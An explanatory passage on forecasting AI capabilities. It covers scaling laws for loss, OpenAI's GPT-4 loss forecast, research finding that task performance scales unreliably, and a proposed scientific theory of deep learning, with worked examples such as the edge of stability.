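The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.20 and the second by 0.16, or 0.8 times as much. If this pattern continues, the loss approaches 1.00, and after six tenfold increases it is 1 + 0.8⁶ = 1.26. A law with three adjustable numbers can fit three runs exactly, so the fit alone is no evidence for it. The evidence comes from the large run, where the forecast could easily fail. If the third loss had been 1.65 instead of 1.64, the same calculation would give 1.34.

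OpenAI made a forecast of this kind for GPT-4. According to its technical report of March 2023, it predicted the model's final loss on a collection of the company's own code by fitting a scaling law to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and the actual loss was very close to it. Outsiders have to take OpenAI's word for the timing, though, because it published the forecast and the result together.

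OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems fairly well, but acknowledged that some abilities were hard to predict. For example, earlier models had done worse as they grew larger on a test of judging whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Three years later, this difference between loss and abilities remains. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes scaling laws for loss as a success but reports mixed results from attempts to extend them to particular tasks. It cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. On some tasks performance falls as models grow, and on others it falls and then recovers.

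In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie and colleagues report that a lower loss doesn't always mean better performance on a task. Even with the same training text and the same text for measuring loss, they found no predictable law in most cases. A law that held in one experimental set-up could also fail in another. They used data from existing studies, and they acknowledge that better measurement methods might overcome some of these problems.

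Part of the irregularity comes from how researchers score a task. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a model must get them all right. If its accuracy on each step rises from 80% to 90% and then to 99%, its success rate on the whole problem rises from 11% to 35% and then to 90%, so steady improvement looks like a sudden leap. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, a careful choice of measure reduces such irregularities but doesn't eliminate them.

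The paper also reports a more encouraging result from 2025, that models trained on the same text have similar abilities if they have the same loss, even when they differ in size, design or how they divide text into tokens. A forecaster can therefore infer one model's abilities from those of another with the same loss. But forecasts about future AI usually concern models with lower loss than any seen before. The result is less helpful for these, because the forecaster still has to extend the relation between loss and ability beyond the data.

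### A scientific theory of deep learning

Scaling laws describe what happens without explaining why. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that an explanation is emerging. They call it "learning mechanics", by analogy with the branches of physics that describe motion. They admit that theory still plays little part in everyday network training.

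They have one large advantage over astronomers. Researchers know the data and the structure of a network, and they know the rule that changes its parameters, which in the simplest case is

new parameters = old parameters − η × (slope of the loss),

where η is a number called the learning rate. They can also record every parameter at every step. When a prediction fails, nobody can blame the equivalent of an undiscovered planet. The difficulty is that millions or billions of parameters affect one another in complicated ways, and that nobody has a simple description of data such as human language.

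The "edge of stability", one of the regularities they list, is an example of a prediction in this field. Suppose the loss near its lowest point is a parabola with curvature s. Each training step multiplies the distance from the lowest point by 1 − ηs, where η is the learning rate. If η is 0.1 and s is 19, the factor is −0.9, so the parameter overshoots but gets closer. If s is 21, the factor is −1.1, and each step ends farther away. The parameter gets closer only if the curvature is below 2/η, which is 20 here.

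This simple theorem suggests that training will break down if the curvature passes the limit. But Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that when many networks train on all their data at every step, the curvature climbs to about 2/η and stays near it, while the loss continues to fall over time. So if we halve the learning rate to 0.05, the curvature should level off at about 40, which anyone can test on a new network.

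Simon and colleagues set out seven standards for a successful theory. It should start from the basic facts of training, make exact mathematical statements, and pass simple experiments that others can repeat. It should cover the training process, the network's internal representations and its final parameters, yet be simple enough to give insight. It should also be useful to engineers, for example by greatly reducing the trial and error in choosing settings such as the learning rate. The theory should be explicit about where it stops working, and they expect it to fail for many small or specially constructed networks.

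The team prefers accurate predictions of typical behaviour to rigorous guarantees about the worst case. This is a sensible response to the history of generalization bounds, but a theory of typical behaviour can miss rare failures. Those failures may matter most in safety work, for which the team hopes to provide "rigorous foundations".

They compare scaling laws to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, as simple regularities that people measured before anyone could derive them, and they list predicting scaling laws among the field's open problems. Deriving exponents already measured would be a retrodiction, like Newton's derivation of Kepler's ellipses. A stronger test would be to calculate the exponent for a new kind of data before anyone had trained a model on it.
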